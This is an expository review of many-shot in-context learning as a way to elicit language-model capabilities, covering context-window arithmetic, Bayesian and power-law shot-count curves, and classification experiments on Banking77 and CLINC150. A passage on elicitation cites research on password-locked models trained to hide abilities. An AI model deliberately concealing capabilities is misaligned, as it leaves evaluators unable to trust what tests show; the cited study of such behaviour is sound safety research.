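# Many-Shot In-Context Learning as a Way to Measure What a Language Model Can Do

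## What many-shot prompting is, and what it means to elicit a capability

In-context learning gets a language model to do a task through its prompt alone, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The user writes out some solved examples of the task, called demonstrations or shots, then adds a case without its answer and lets the model continue the text. Many-shot in-context learning uses roughly a hundred to several thousand shots, compared with between one and a few dozen in few-shot prompting, though the cutoff varies between papers.

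Many tests give a model only a few examples, or none. If a model's score keeps rising as many-shot prompting adds more examples, the shorter test may have underestimated what the model can do. The higher score alone isn't enough to tell, because the answer depends on why the score rose.

A three-shot prompt from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), with one word pair to a line, looks like this:

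```
Fill in the dots:
the sea - la mer
oysters - huitre
the window - la fenetre
cheese - ...
```

A capable model continues with *fromage*. No line mentions French or translation, so the model has to infer both the task and the answer's format from three pairs.

*Structured Prompting* (2022) gives the general recipe. A template turns each input and its output into a piece of text $d_i$, for example "Sentence: ... Sentiment: ...". The user strings $N$ such pieces together, appends the new input $x$ in the same template, and takes the candidate answer to which the model assigns the highest probability:

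$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y \mid d_1, \dots, d_N, x)$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of permitted answers. For open-ended tasks, such as writing a mathematical solution, the model writes its answer freely. With $N = 0$, the model has only the input and perhaps an instruction. A plot of the score against $N$ is called a shot-count curve.

### How a short context window made few-shot the convention

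The terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot, as commonly used now, date from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it zero-shot, with only an instruction; one-shot, with an instruction and one demonstration; and few-shot, with as many demonstrations as would fit in its context window, the most text it could take in at once. That window was 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which typically left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. More demonstrations were usually but not always better, and where a dataset had a separate development set, they tried several counts on it and used the best one on the test set.

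So prompts had few examples because the context window was small, not because researchers had found that fifty were enough. The habit has continued even though that limit no longer applies. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) studies models with up to 235 billion parameters, but the largest of its seven shot counts is 32.

Context windows have grown to 128,000 tokens in models such as GPT-4o, and to several million in some others. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) credits two 2024 studies, by Agarwal and colleagues and by Bertsch and colleagues, with showing that hundreds or thousands of demonstrations can substantially improve on few-shot prompting in various tasks. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites the same work by Agarwal and colleagues for the point that the largest number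 of demonstrations may not give the best result. Long prompts also take a lot of computation. According to *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people therefore often draw one random set of demonstrations, store the model's processing of that set, and reuse it for every test question.

How many demonstrations a window holds depends on how long each one is. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, worked this out for a window of 128,000 tokens. Some of their figures, with the token averages rounded:

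| Dataset | Task | Average tokens per demonstration | Most demonstrations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Sorting requests into 150 intents | 9 | 7,252 |
| Banking77 | Sorting bank customers' queries into 77 intents | 13 | 5,386 |
| FLORES-200 | Translation | 64 to 102 | 570 to 1,965 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems with full solutions | 186 to 408 | 286 to 653 |
| XLSUM | Summarising news articles | 621 | 220 |

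A Banking77 demonstration is one short query ("I have multiple of the same transaction") and a tag, `transaction_charged_twice`, while a MATH demonstration is a problem and its full step-by-step solution. A thousand of the longer MATH solutions would take about 400,000 tokens, so the same model can easily fit a thousand shots in its context window for one task but not for another.

The average example lengths for the short tasks look too low. If 5,386 Banking77 examples fill 128,000 tokens, each takes about 24 tokens, not the listed 13, which probably leaves out the label or the words of the template. The context window can also hold more examples than the training set contains. For TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, 6,272 demonstrations fit, but the training set has only 5,500 questions. Zou and colleagues repeated examples when a training set ran out.

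By the same arithmetic, GPT-3's 2,048-token window would have held about 85 Banking77 examples, just over one for each of the 77 intents, and between 5 and 11 MATH solutions. It would have held about 115 CLINC150 examples, fewer than the number of labels, so no prompt of that length could have shown the model an example of every label.

### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

Capability elicitation means trying to get a model's best possible performance on a task, so that a test does not understate what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score it reaches with better elicitation. Good elicitation is important when developers test for dangerous abilities, because a developer who misses one may release a model that should have been withheld.

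Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) informally define what it means to exhibit and to possess a capability in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. In their example of translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary would supply the translations.

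On this account, a model has a capability if some prompt elicits it. One working prompt proves that the model has it, but however many prompts fail, a better one might still be found. Greenblatt and colleagues, whose experiments concern models trained to hide abilities, accept that absence is therefore hard to show. A many-shot prompt is another attempt to find a prompt that works. It can raise the lower bound on what a model can do, but if performance stays flat as examples are added, this does not establish an upper bound.

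*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), by contrast, counts a capability as present only if performance, averaged over a distribution of prompts, stays clearly above a baseline and persists under small changes in wording. An ability that appears only after a thousand demonstrations would fail that test under ordinary prompts. It could still count as *latent*, the paper's word for what prompting or steering can bring out without training. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition seems better for questions of misuse, because someone with bad intentions needs only one prompt that works.

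Whether a thousand demonstrations elicit a capability or supply it depends on what they contain. A thousand French–English word pairs are a small dictionary, and if the test words are among them, the model only has to look them up. If the evaluator has kept the test words out, a model that gives the right answer for "cheese" must have learned it in training. In that case the pairs work much like the instruction to act as a translator, but are longer.

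With classification, it is harder to tell how much of the ability comes from the model and how much from the prompt. A prompt with 5,386 Banking77 examples has about 70 for each intent, so a new query will often closely resemble one already in the prompt, and the model may only need to copy that example's label. In the many-shot classification tests of *Learning how to Forget* (2026), the labels are bare numbers, and only the demonstrations show which class each number stands for. The model has to get that mapping from the prompt, but it may already have been able to tell one kind of question from another.

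Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, have put a number on the parallel question for fine-tuning, which is further training that does change the weights: does it draw out a latent ability or teach one that was absent? They add up how badly the model predicts each training label just before it learns from that label, and subtract the loss the finished model still incurs on fresh examples:

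$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \,\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on example $i$ with the weights $\theta_{i-1}$ from before training on it, and $\theta^*$ are the final weights. The total measures how much generally useful structure the model has learned from the data. Random labels give a total near zero, because learning them doesn't help with anything else.

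Prompting changes no weights, so the measure applies only by analogy, but it is still useful. We can test how well the model predicts each demonstration's label from the demonstrations before it. If the errors die away after the first ten of 1,000 demonstrations, the model learned very little from the other 990, and it would be odd to say that they provided the capability. If the errors shrink slowly over hundreds of examples, the model is learning something from the prompt. If the errors never shrink but the test score rises, the entries are probably arbitrary, as in a real dictionary, and help only with the items they list. Whether a prompt is reasonable therefore depends on what the demonstrations contain that the model lacked, not on how many there are, and the definition gives no rule for how much is too much.

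### Four reasons why a score may rise

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open, in a footnote, whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognised patterns from its training. Either could explain a rising score. At least two simpler explanations are also possible, and they affect the criticism of few-shot tests in different ways.

Examples can raise a score by teaching the model the form of the answer. In LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% few-shot. Without examples, nothing in the prompt indicates to a plain language model that the answer must be one final word, so it spreads its probability over other valid continuations. Fill-in-the-blank examples convey this restriction, although a single example lowered the score to 72.5%. The zero-shot runs also used a different layout, so the comparison doesn't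 isolate the effect of the examples. The gain shows that the zero-shot test understated what GPT-3 could do, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-3 understood the passages any better with examples. It is much weaker evidence that a ten-shot test would understate the model, because a few examples are usually enough to teach a format. A clear instruction or a more lenient scoring script may also fix the problem. Donoway and colleagues likewise treat learning a format as an early, temporary effect, distinct from acquiring a capability.

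A model can need many more examples to learn which labels exist. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates answers outside the permitted set, such as "neutral" where only positive and negative count, from answers that have the right meaning but use wording the scoring script does not accept. On nine classification datasets and four models, correcting these two kinds of failure accounted for a large part of the improvement from zero-shot prompting to five demonstrations. The models hardly got better at choosing between valid labels, and detailed instructions did about as well as the examples. But five demonstrations can show at most five labels. On Banking77 or CLINC150, a prompt can still be introducing new labels after a hundred examples or more, and the score can rise for that reason alone. In such a case, a few-shot test understates what the model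 can do. Listing Banking77's 77 intents at the top of the prompt may fix this, and an evaluator should try that before attributing the gain to the large number of examples.

Task recognition fits the word "elicitation" best, because the model already has the ability and the demonstrations only indicate which ability is wanted, as the three word pairs above point to French. A few-shot test that failed to trigger that ability would clearly underestimate the model. But *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3 and two other model families on classification, found that recognition alone gives a respectable score that does not improve with more demonstrations. If this holds for current models, recognition stops raising the score sooner than the other causes do, so a rise between ten examples and a thousand needs another explanation. That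 makes it harder to read a long upward curve as the slow uncovering of a hidden skill. There may be exceptions, such as a labelling scheme so subtle that a few examples fit several known tasks equally well.

Pan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for task learning, in which the model learns an input-output rule from the demonstrations that it did not already have. Performance improved consistently with more demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that models can learn truly novel tasks from a prompt, but that associations between labels from pretraining persist however many examples contradict them. When a score rises because the model learned the task from the prompt, the few-shot and many-shot scores are both correct measures of what the model could do with the examples it was given. An evaluator who wants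 to know which skills a model gained in training should therefore not count the difference as an elicitation gap. An evaluator who wants to know what a user with a thousand solved examples could make the model do should count all of it, and then ask how easily such a user could get the examples.

Which of these is at work cannot be determined from the starting score because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a latent ability and an absent one can begin from the same zero-shot result. There may also be more than one cause. On Banking77, the first few demonstrations may teach the model that an answer is a short tag with underscores, the next hundred may show it most of the tags, and the thousands after that may show where this particular bank divides one complaint from another. The curve combines all of these effects. Separating them requires experiments that alter the demonstrations, for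 instance by scrambling their labels.

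## Theory: how performance should change with the number of examples

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives how a model's score would change with the number of examples if demonstrations raised it only through task recognition. The derivation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The resulting formula can produce a curve that stays flat for dozens of examples and then climbs steeply, even though the model learns nothing new about the task.

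### The Bayesian law, step by step

Suppose the model learned a fixed list of tasks, $T_1$ to $T_M$, during training. Before the model sees any demonstrations, each task $T_m$ has a prior probability $\rho_m$, and the priors add up to 1. Translation into French might have a fairly high prior because training text contains a lot of it, while one bank's scheme for tagging complaints might have a very low one.

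Each task also has a likelihood, $P_m$, which is the probability of seeing the demonstration if $T_m$ is the task. Arora and colleagues assume that all the demonstrations in a prompt are identical, so each task needs only one such number. The probability of $n$ demonstrations in a row is then $P_m^n$, and Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the probability of each task after those $n$ demonstrations:

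$$p(T_m \mid n) = \frac{\rho_m P_m^{\,n}}{\sum_{j} \rho_j P_j^{\,n}}$$

If one task makes the demonstrations even slightly more probable than its rivals do, it gains on them with every example, and its posterior eventually approaches 1. To predict the next answer, the model averages over the tasks, weighting each by its posterior:

$$p_n = \sum_m P_m \, p(T_m \mid n) = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n}}$$

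Real demonstrations run to several tokens, and some carry more information than others. Arora and colleagues therefore replace $n$ with $Kn$, where $K$ is an efficiency coefficient that they fit to the data. With $K = 1$, each demonstration counts as one full update. With $K = 0.05$, it takes twenty demonstrations to make one. If we also lump all the rival tasks together, the law becomes

$$p_n = \frac{\rho\,(P^+)^{Kn+1} + (1-\rho)\,(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho\,(P^+)^{Kn} + (1-\rho)\,(P^-)^{Kn}}$$

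Here $\rho$ is the prior probability of the right task, $P^+$ is the probability of the right answer under that task, and $P^-$ is its probability under the rival tasks. The odds in favour of the right task start at $\rho/(1-\rho)$, and each demonstration multiplies them by $(P^+/P^-)^K$.

### A worked example

For a task with a prior of 0.01, $P^+ = 0.8$, $P^- = 0.4$ and $K = 0.05$, the odds begin at 1 to 99 and double every twenty shots. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a model that is much worse at the task, with $P^+ = 0.45$.

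| Shots | Posterior of the right task, $P^+ = 0.8$ | Probability of the right answer, $P^+ = 0.8$ | Probability of the right answer, $P^+ = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.404 | 0.401 |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| 100 | 24% | 0.498 | 0.401 |
| 200 | 91% | 0.765 | 0.402 |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 0.800 | 0.405 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.800 | 0.439 |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 0.800 | 0.450 |

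With $P^+ = 0.8$, the first five shots add less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the second hundred add 27 points. A five-shot test would measure about half the performance the model reaches with 400 shots. This is an elicitation gap in the strictest sense, because the model's knowledge of the task was 0.8 from the start and the examples only led it to use that knowledge.

The curve reaches its halfway point when the odds are even, at

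$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln\left((1-\rho)/\rho\right)}{K \ln\left(P^+/P^-\right)}$$

which is about 133 shots here. A prior ten times smaller would add only 66 or so, because the prior enters through its logarithm. Halving $K$ would double the number.

With $P^+ = 0.45$, no number of examples can raise the probability above 0.45, because that is the limit of what the model knows about the task. The probability also rises much more slowly, reaching its halfway point at 780 shots, because the right task and its alternatives now give nearly the same predictions, so each example does little to separate them. An evaluator who stopped at 400 shots would see an almost flat line and would correctly conclude that more examples would improve performance very little.

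But at five shots the strong and the weak model look the same. With one sampled answer per question, marked right or wrong, an evaluator would need roughly 100,000 questions per model to reliably tell 0.405 from 0.401. So a flat start is poor evidence of a low ceiling. It's also a poor basis for extrapolation, because $P^+$ can't be inferred from the flat part of the curve.

The scoring method can also change the curve's shape. The law describes the probability of the right answer, but many tests check only whether the model's most probable answer is right. On a two-option question, the model with $P^+ = 0.8$ would be wrong until about 100 shots, where the probability of the right answer passes 0.5, and right after that. In a real test, questions would switch from wrong to right at different numbers of shots, which would smooth out the jump, but accuracy could still rise much more abruptly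 than the probabilities.

The example also qualifies Pan and colleagues' finding that recognition does not improve with more demonstrations. Under the Bayesian law, recognition can keep raising a score for hundreds of shots if the prior and $K$ are low enough. Common classification tasks probably have high priors, so a few examples are enough to identify which one the user wants. A $K$ of 0.05 is also plausible, since Arora and colleagues fitted values from about 0.015 to 1.5, depending on the dataset, for two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A long upward curve can therefore come from slow recognition as well as from learning.

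### Three rival formulas

Arora and colleagues compare their law with three others, which describe the loss $L(n) = -\ln p_n$, a number that falls as the right answer becomes more probable. They take the power law and the bounded power law from earlier work by Anil and colleagues, and add the logistic law themselves:

$$L_{\text{power}}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + E$$

$$L_{\text{bounded}}(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + E$$

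$$L_{\text{logistic}}(n) = \frac{C}{1 + (n/n_c)^{\alpha}} + E$$

In all three formulas, $E$ is the loss that remains however many examples the prompt holds, $C$ sets the size of the improvement, and $\alpha$ sets its speed. The power law falls most steeply over the first few examples and gives an infinite loss at zero shots, so it can't describe a zero-shot score. The other two formulas start from a finite loss, $C + E$. Their loss changes little until $n$ gets near $n_c$, and they differ only in whether the 1 in the denominator is inside the power.

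The formulas differ in how much they imply very long prompts should help. Under a power law with $\alpha = 0.5$, halving the remaining improvable loss always takes four times as many examples, so more examples still help at 10,000 shots. Under the Bayesian law, the remaining gap shrinks exponentially once the right task is the most probable one. In the worked example, it falls from 0.035 at 200 shots to about 0.001 at 300, and further examples would barely reduce it.

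### How well the formulas fit

The first test used synthetic data. Arora and colleagues trained small networks, with up to 114 million parameters, on strings of symbols from five random processes, then prompted them with a series of short strings from one of the five. They measured the probability that a network gave to the last symbol of each string. Networks with one or two layers did not learn in context, so the averages cover only the deeper networks.

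They report a normalised error: the typical distance between the fitted and the true curve, divided by the average height of the true curve. An error of 0.05 means that a formula typically misses by 5% of the average probability. When they fitted the formulas to whole curves, the errors were almost equal, from 0.027 for the logistic law to 0.028 for the Bayesian one. To test extrapolation, they fitted only the first part of each curve and measured the error on the rest. Averaging their results over the five network depths gives:

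| Part of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Bounded power | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law predicts clearly better than the other laws only when it is fitted to the first 5% of the curve. An evaluator would care most about this case, because it means predicting a long curve from a few shots, but the advantage disappears by 10%. The advantage also depends on simplifying the law. The full version needs a separate likelihood for examples of every task under every other task, and most of these can't be determined from a curve. That version fitted whole curves slightly better (0.027) but extrapolated worst of all, with an error of 0.182.

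The evidence for any one formula is weaker on real models. Arora and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on six datasets that included true-or-false statements, logic questions and personality questionnaires. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic law, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic law's error was significantly lower than the Bayesian law's. Errors also varied widely between datasets. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Bayesian law's error was below 1% on one of the personality questionnaires and about 11% on the logic questions, where all four formulas did equally badly.

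These prompts filled context windows of only 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens, so we can't infer from the fits what happens at the lengths that current models accept. Arora and colleagues also found that many models got worse near the end of the window, and they left out the last 10% of it. That is reasonable for studying how models learn from examples, but all four formulas describe curves that only improve, so the omitted data were the most likely to contradict them. An evaluator who uses a fitted curve to predict the score of a full prompt is predicting performance in the range that the fits left out.

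The Bayesian law has an advantage over the others because its parameters can be interpreted. Arora and colleagues report that post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, lowered the prior of discouraged behaviour more than the knowledge behind it. Such interpretations need some care. On CREAK, a true-or-false test of common-sense claims, the fitted $P^+$ was 0.89 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 0.53, close to chance, for the base model. The base model may know less, but Arora and colleagues note that it also degraded in long prompts, so its lower $P^+$ could reflect either or both.

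### Identical examples and Bayesian learners

The proof of the law assumes that every demonstration is the same, but useful prompts contain different ones. Suppose that half the examples have a probability of 0.99 under the right task and 0.79 under its rivals, and the other half have probabilities of 0.61 and 0.01. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.4, as in the worked example, but the log odds in favor of the right task would grow about three times as fast, because each example of the second kind almost rules out the rivals. Fitting $K$ compensates for this kind of error, which makes the law usable, but the fitted value depends on the particular mix of examples and may not carry over to another prompt. The law also doesn't account for demonstrations that each introduce a new label, as they do on Banking77.

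A good fit doesn't show that a model reasons in a Bayesian way either, and Arora and colleagues don't claim that it does, since the other formulas fit equally well. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a more direct test. Take someone who starts with no opinion about a coin and sees seven heads in ten tosses. By Bayes' theorem, they should give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Now they imagine one more toss, using that same 2/3 chance. If it comes up heads, their estimate rises to 9/13, and if tails, it drops to 8/13, but the weighted average is still 2/3. Imagined data can't teach them anything. For a model $p$ and data $z_1, \dots, z_n$ whose order doesn't matter, the requirement is

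$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

for every $k$. Statisticians call it the martingale property. Falck and colleagues let language models continue simple synthetic datasets and checked whether the predictions stayed put on average. Over short continuations they did, but over longer ones they drifted. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data in the way that Bayesian learning requires. The models were Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of them old by now, and the experiments were deliberately artificial. Still, they are a reason to treat the Bayesian law as a convenient description of some curves and not as an account of what happens inside the model.

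### When a model uses its examples badly

A curve can also flatten because the model makes poor use of the later examples. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) measured this by comparing small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with the best possible learner. Each task was to work out an unknown wavy function from noisy points on it. They trained the transformers on prompts of up to 50 examples and tested them with up to 100.

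The transformers needed at most 10% more examples than the ideal learner to reach an accuracy that took about 19 examples on average, but about 45% more to reach their highest accuracy. Their error kept falling with more examples, so an ordinary plot of performance against the number of examples would not have revealed this growing inefficiency.

Joo and Klabjan explain this by splitting the error in two. One part is the error that even the ideal learner makes with $n$ examples, and it shrinks towards zero. The other is the model's own excess error, $\varepsilon$, which they assume never falls below some fixed level. If the ideal learner's error is roughly $c/\sqrt{n}$, then reaching a target error $q$ takes

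$$n_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{c^2}{q^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad n_{\text{model}} = \frac{c^2}{(q - \varepsilon)^2}$$

With $c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the ideal learner needs 25 examples to reach a target of 0.2, and the model needs 44. For a target of 0.1, they need 100 and 400 respectively, and for 0.06, they need 278 and 10,000. The model never reaches 0.05.

Joo and Klabjan call this inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning. That claim is stronger than their theorem, which assumes that the excess error doesn't vanish. They support the assumption by showing that larger networks and longer training prompts reduced the excess error without changing its shape, but even the larger networks were small, and the experiments covered only one family of functions. If large language models behave the same way, a plateau would not show that the examples contain no more useful information,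 and another method, such as fine-tuning, might learn more from them.

### Tasks outside the training set

The most serious limitation of the Bayesian law is that it assumes a fixed list of tasks. If the user's task isn't on the list, more demonstrations only shift probability toward whichever listed task fits them best. A strict Bayesian learner can never learn a rule whose prior probability is zero. Real models might be able to, and several theoretical studies from 2025 and 2026 examine under what conditions.

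In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on linear functions. Each task is a list of ten weights, $w$, and each example is a random input $x$ with its output $w \cdot x$. All the weight vectors have length 1, so the possible tasks form a sphere. In training, the transformers saw only tasks within a certain angle of one pole. Goddard and colleagues then tested them on tasks from the whole sphere, with 50 examples in each prompt.

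A Bayesian who assumed that only the training tasks were possible could at best choose the one nearest to the new task. Transformers trained on a region narrower than about 120° also did well only on tasks like those in training, although those trained on regions of 45° or more had some success elsewhere. Transformers trained on regions wider than about 120° solved tasks from every part of the sphere about equally well, including ones almost opposite the pole. They had learned something close to a general method for fitting lines, and they beat the Bayesian outside the training region. Adding noise to the outputs raised the threshold to about 135°.

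On a sphere in ten dimensions, the 120° training region covers about 94% of the surface, so these transformers needed training examples from nearly the whole space of tasks before they could handle the rest. In three dimensions, where the threshold was about the same, the region covers 75%. When there were too few different training tasks, the transformers memorised them and did badly on new tasks even within the training region. Goddard and colleagues also cite work by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on linear tasks at right angles to all those in training. The transformers' success on some new tasks shows that a model can learn a new rule from its prompt, so the ceiling in the Bayesian law is not absolute, but these new rules belonged to a family on which the transformers had been trained heavily.

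How far a new task may differ from the old ones is a question that Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, answer exactly for a simplified network with linear attention. They also use linear functions, but describe the training and test tasks by how strongly each set varies in each direction, written as matrices $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$. The expected error has two parts:

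$$\text{error} \approx e_{\text{scalar}} + \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(C_{\text{test}}\,A\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights, and $e_{\text{scalar}}$ does not depend on how the directions of the two sets line up. The matrix $A$ depends on the training tasks, the noise and the number of examples in the prompt, and it gives the most weight to directions that were weak in training. Test tasks that rely on those directions therefore have the largest errors. Across different sets of test tasks, the second term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the errors of a two-layer transformer.

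Training on a greater variety of tasks therefore lowers the error if the test tasks match the training tasks well, but can raise it if they match badly. The formula is less informative about shot-count curves, because it covers the case where prompts are the same length in training and testing, whereas an evaluator tests one trained model as its prompt grows.

A model may face a familiar task with unfamiliar inputs. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyse a one-layer transformer that answers by comparing a new input with the inputs in its prompt and averaging their labels, giving more weight to the closest matches. The trained network makes these comparisons along the directions in which the training inputs lie. If all the test inputs lie at right angles to those directions, every comparison comes out equal and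 the network takes a plain average of all the labels, which Deng and colleagues show is no better than random guessing.

This result is striking because the new input is already in the prompt, with its correct label and no noise, so the answer could simply be looked up. The error formula assumes that the prompt shows each input equally often. It doesn't include the number of demonstrations, so repeating the whole set a hundred times wouldn't change the error. A deeper network might well solve the task, but the example shows that a curve can be completely flat even when the prompt has all the information the task requires.

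These results all depend on knowing how far a test task is from the training data. This is easy with linear functions, because the angle between two weight vectors measures how different two tasks are. Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less clear how to measure the similarity of more complex tasks. Nobody can yet use the theory to work out whether a given language model can learn from its prompt to sort a bank's complaints or translate a language with few written texts.

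## Experiments that add examples on familiar tasks

Most experiments with many-shot prompting use kinds of task that certainly appeared in the models' training data, such as sorting questions by topic, summarising a conversation or translating a sentence. The experimenters keep the model and the test questions fixed, add solved examples to the prompt, and record how the score changes as the number of examples grows. The score is far higher with a thousand examples than with ten on some of these tasks, but it hardly changes on others, and in several experiments it falls.

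### Classification with many labels

Some of the largest gains come from text classification. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested five small open-weight models: Mistral-7B, Qwen 2.5-7B and three versions of Llama-2-7B with context windows of about 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. They used 250 test questions from each of five classification datasets and averaged every score over ten random draws of the examples. For the Llama-2 version with the longest window, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. The standard error on 250 questions is about two points at an accuracy near 90%, so chance can't explain a gain that large.

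A short context window would have hidden most of the gain from adding examples. The original Llama-2 had room for only about 100 Banking77 examples and reached 56% accuracy, while the 80,000-token version of the same model reached 88%.

Bertsch and colleagues define a curve's saturation point as the smallest tested number of examples that reaches 95% of the model's best accuracy. The table lists their saturation points beside an estimate of how many of the labels a random set of examples would contain if all labels were equally common. They refer to CLINC150 as Clinic-150 and count 151 labels because they include one for requests that fit no intent.

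| Dataset | Labels | Labels shown by 10 examples | Labels shown by 100 examples | Saturation, Llama-2 (80,000 tokens) | Saturation, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 84% | 100% | 75 | 50 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 18% | 87% | 500 | 500 |
| NLU | 68 | 14% | 77% | 500 | 250 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 12% | 73% | 750 | 500 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 6% | 49% | 1,000 | 750 |

Ten examples from Clinic-150 leave out at least 141 of its labels. The experimenters restricted the models' output to valid labels, so a model couldn't lose points by inventing one. But the prompt included no instructions or list of labels, so it gave no information about intents missing from the examples. Much of the improvement from 10 examples to 1,000 could therefore come from the models learning what the labels are.

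To test this, they removed a random half of the labels and measured saturation again. The 80,000-token Llama-2 saturated at 23% of its longest prompt instead of 50% on Clinic-150, and at 29% instead of 43% on Banking77. On TREC-fine, it saturated later, at 32% instead of 25%. So the number of labels matters, but it isn't the whole explanation. With Clinic-150's full set of labels, 500 random examples would already include about 96% of them, but the model still needed 1,000 examples to saturate.

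Zou and colleagues found similar rises in larger models. They tested eleven open-weight models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at prompt lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 200 test questions per task and three random seeds. The scores below are averages over five tasks: four text classification datasets and a puzzle in which the model names a shape from the code that draws it.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
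|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (123B) | 49.2 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.8 | 66.1 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 36.4 | 65.3 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.4 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 31.6 | 57.3 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 72.9 |

A 1,000-token prompt holds about 42 Banking77 examples, too few to show all 77 intents. An 8,000-token prompt holds about 340, which would show nearly all of them, yet the average score across the five tasks rose by another 7 to 11 points between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. This suggests a gain beyond learning the labels, but some of the increase may come from new labels in DialogRE, a task in which the model names the relation between two people or things in a television dialogue. DialogRE has 36 relation types, and its examples are so long that an 8,000-token prompt holds only about 25 of them, so longer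 prompts still introduced new labels.

Not every classification task improved. On GoEmotions, where the model sorts online comments by emotion, scores went up and down without a trend. Zou and colleagues suspect that the annotators disagreed too much about the right answers, and they left the dataset out of the averages above. LongICLBench, a set of classification tasks that Li and colleagues published in 2024, also includes some on which longer prompts didn't reliably help. Bertsch and colleagues reply that on those tasks, models either scored close to zero with short prompts or were already getting worse between one example and ten. Both studies found improvement on Banking77, the only dataset they share. The reply is reasonable, but it also means that the gains Bertsch and colleagues report come from tasks on which a few examples already worked.

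Adding examples tends to help less when a task has only two or three labels. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) gave five open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters pairs of sentences and asked whether the second follows from the first. A few examples that represented each answer worked as well as larger sets or better, though the result varied with the model and the dataset.

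### A plateau made of two points

In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) added Banking77 examples to the prompt up to the limit of a 128,000-token window. They report that the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rises steadily and then levels off at about 50 to 70 examples per intent, or 3,850 to 5,390 examples in total.

The evidence for that plateau is weak. The listed counts run from one to five examples per intent, then jump to 50 and 70. Accuracy was 80.8% at 50 and 82.3% at 70, and the context window had no room for a higher count. Reshuffling the prompt changed accuracy by two to three points, which is more than the difference between those two results, and the number of test questions is not reported. Accuracy may have levelled off long before 3,850 examples, as the saturation points of 500 and 750 in the earlier study would suggest, or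 it may still be rising slowly.

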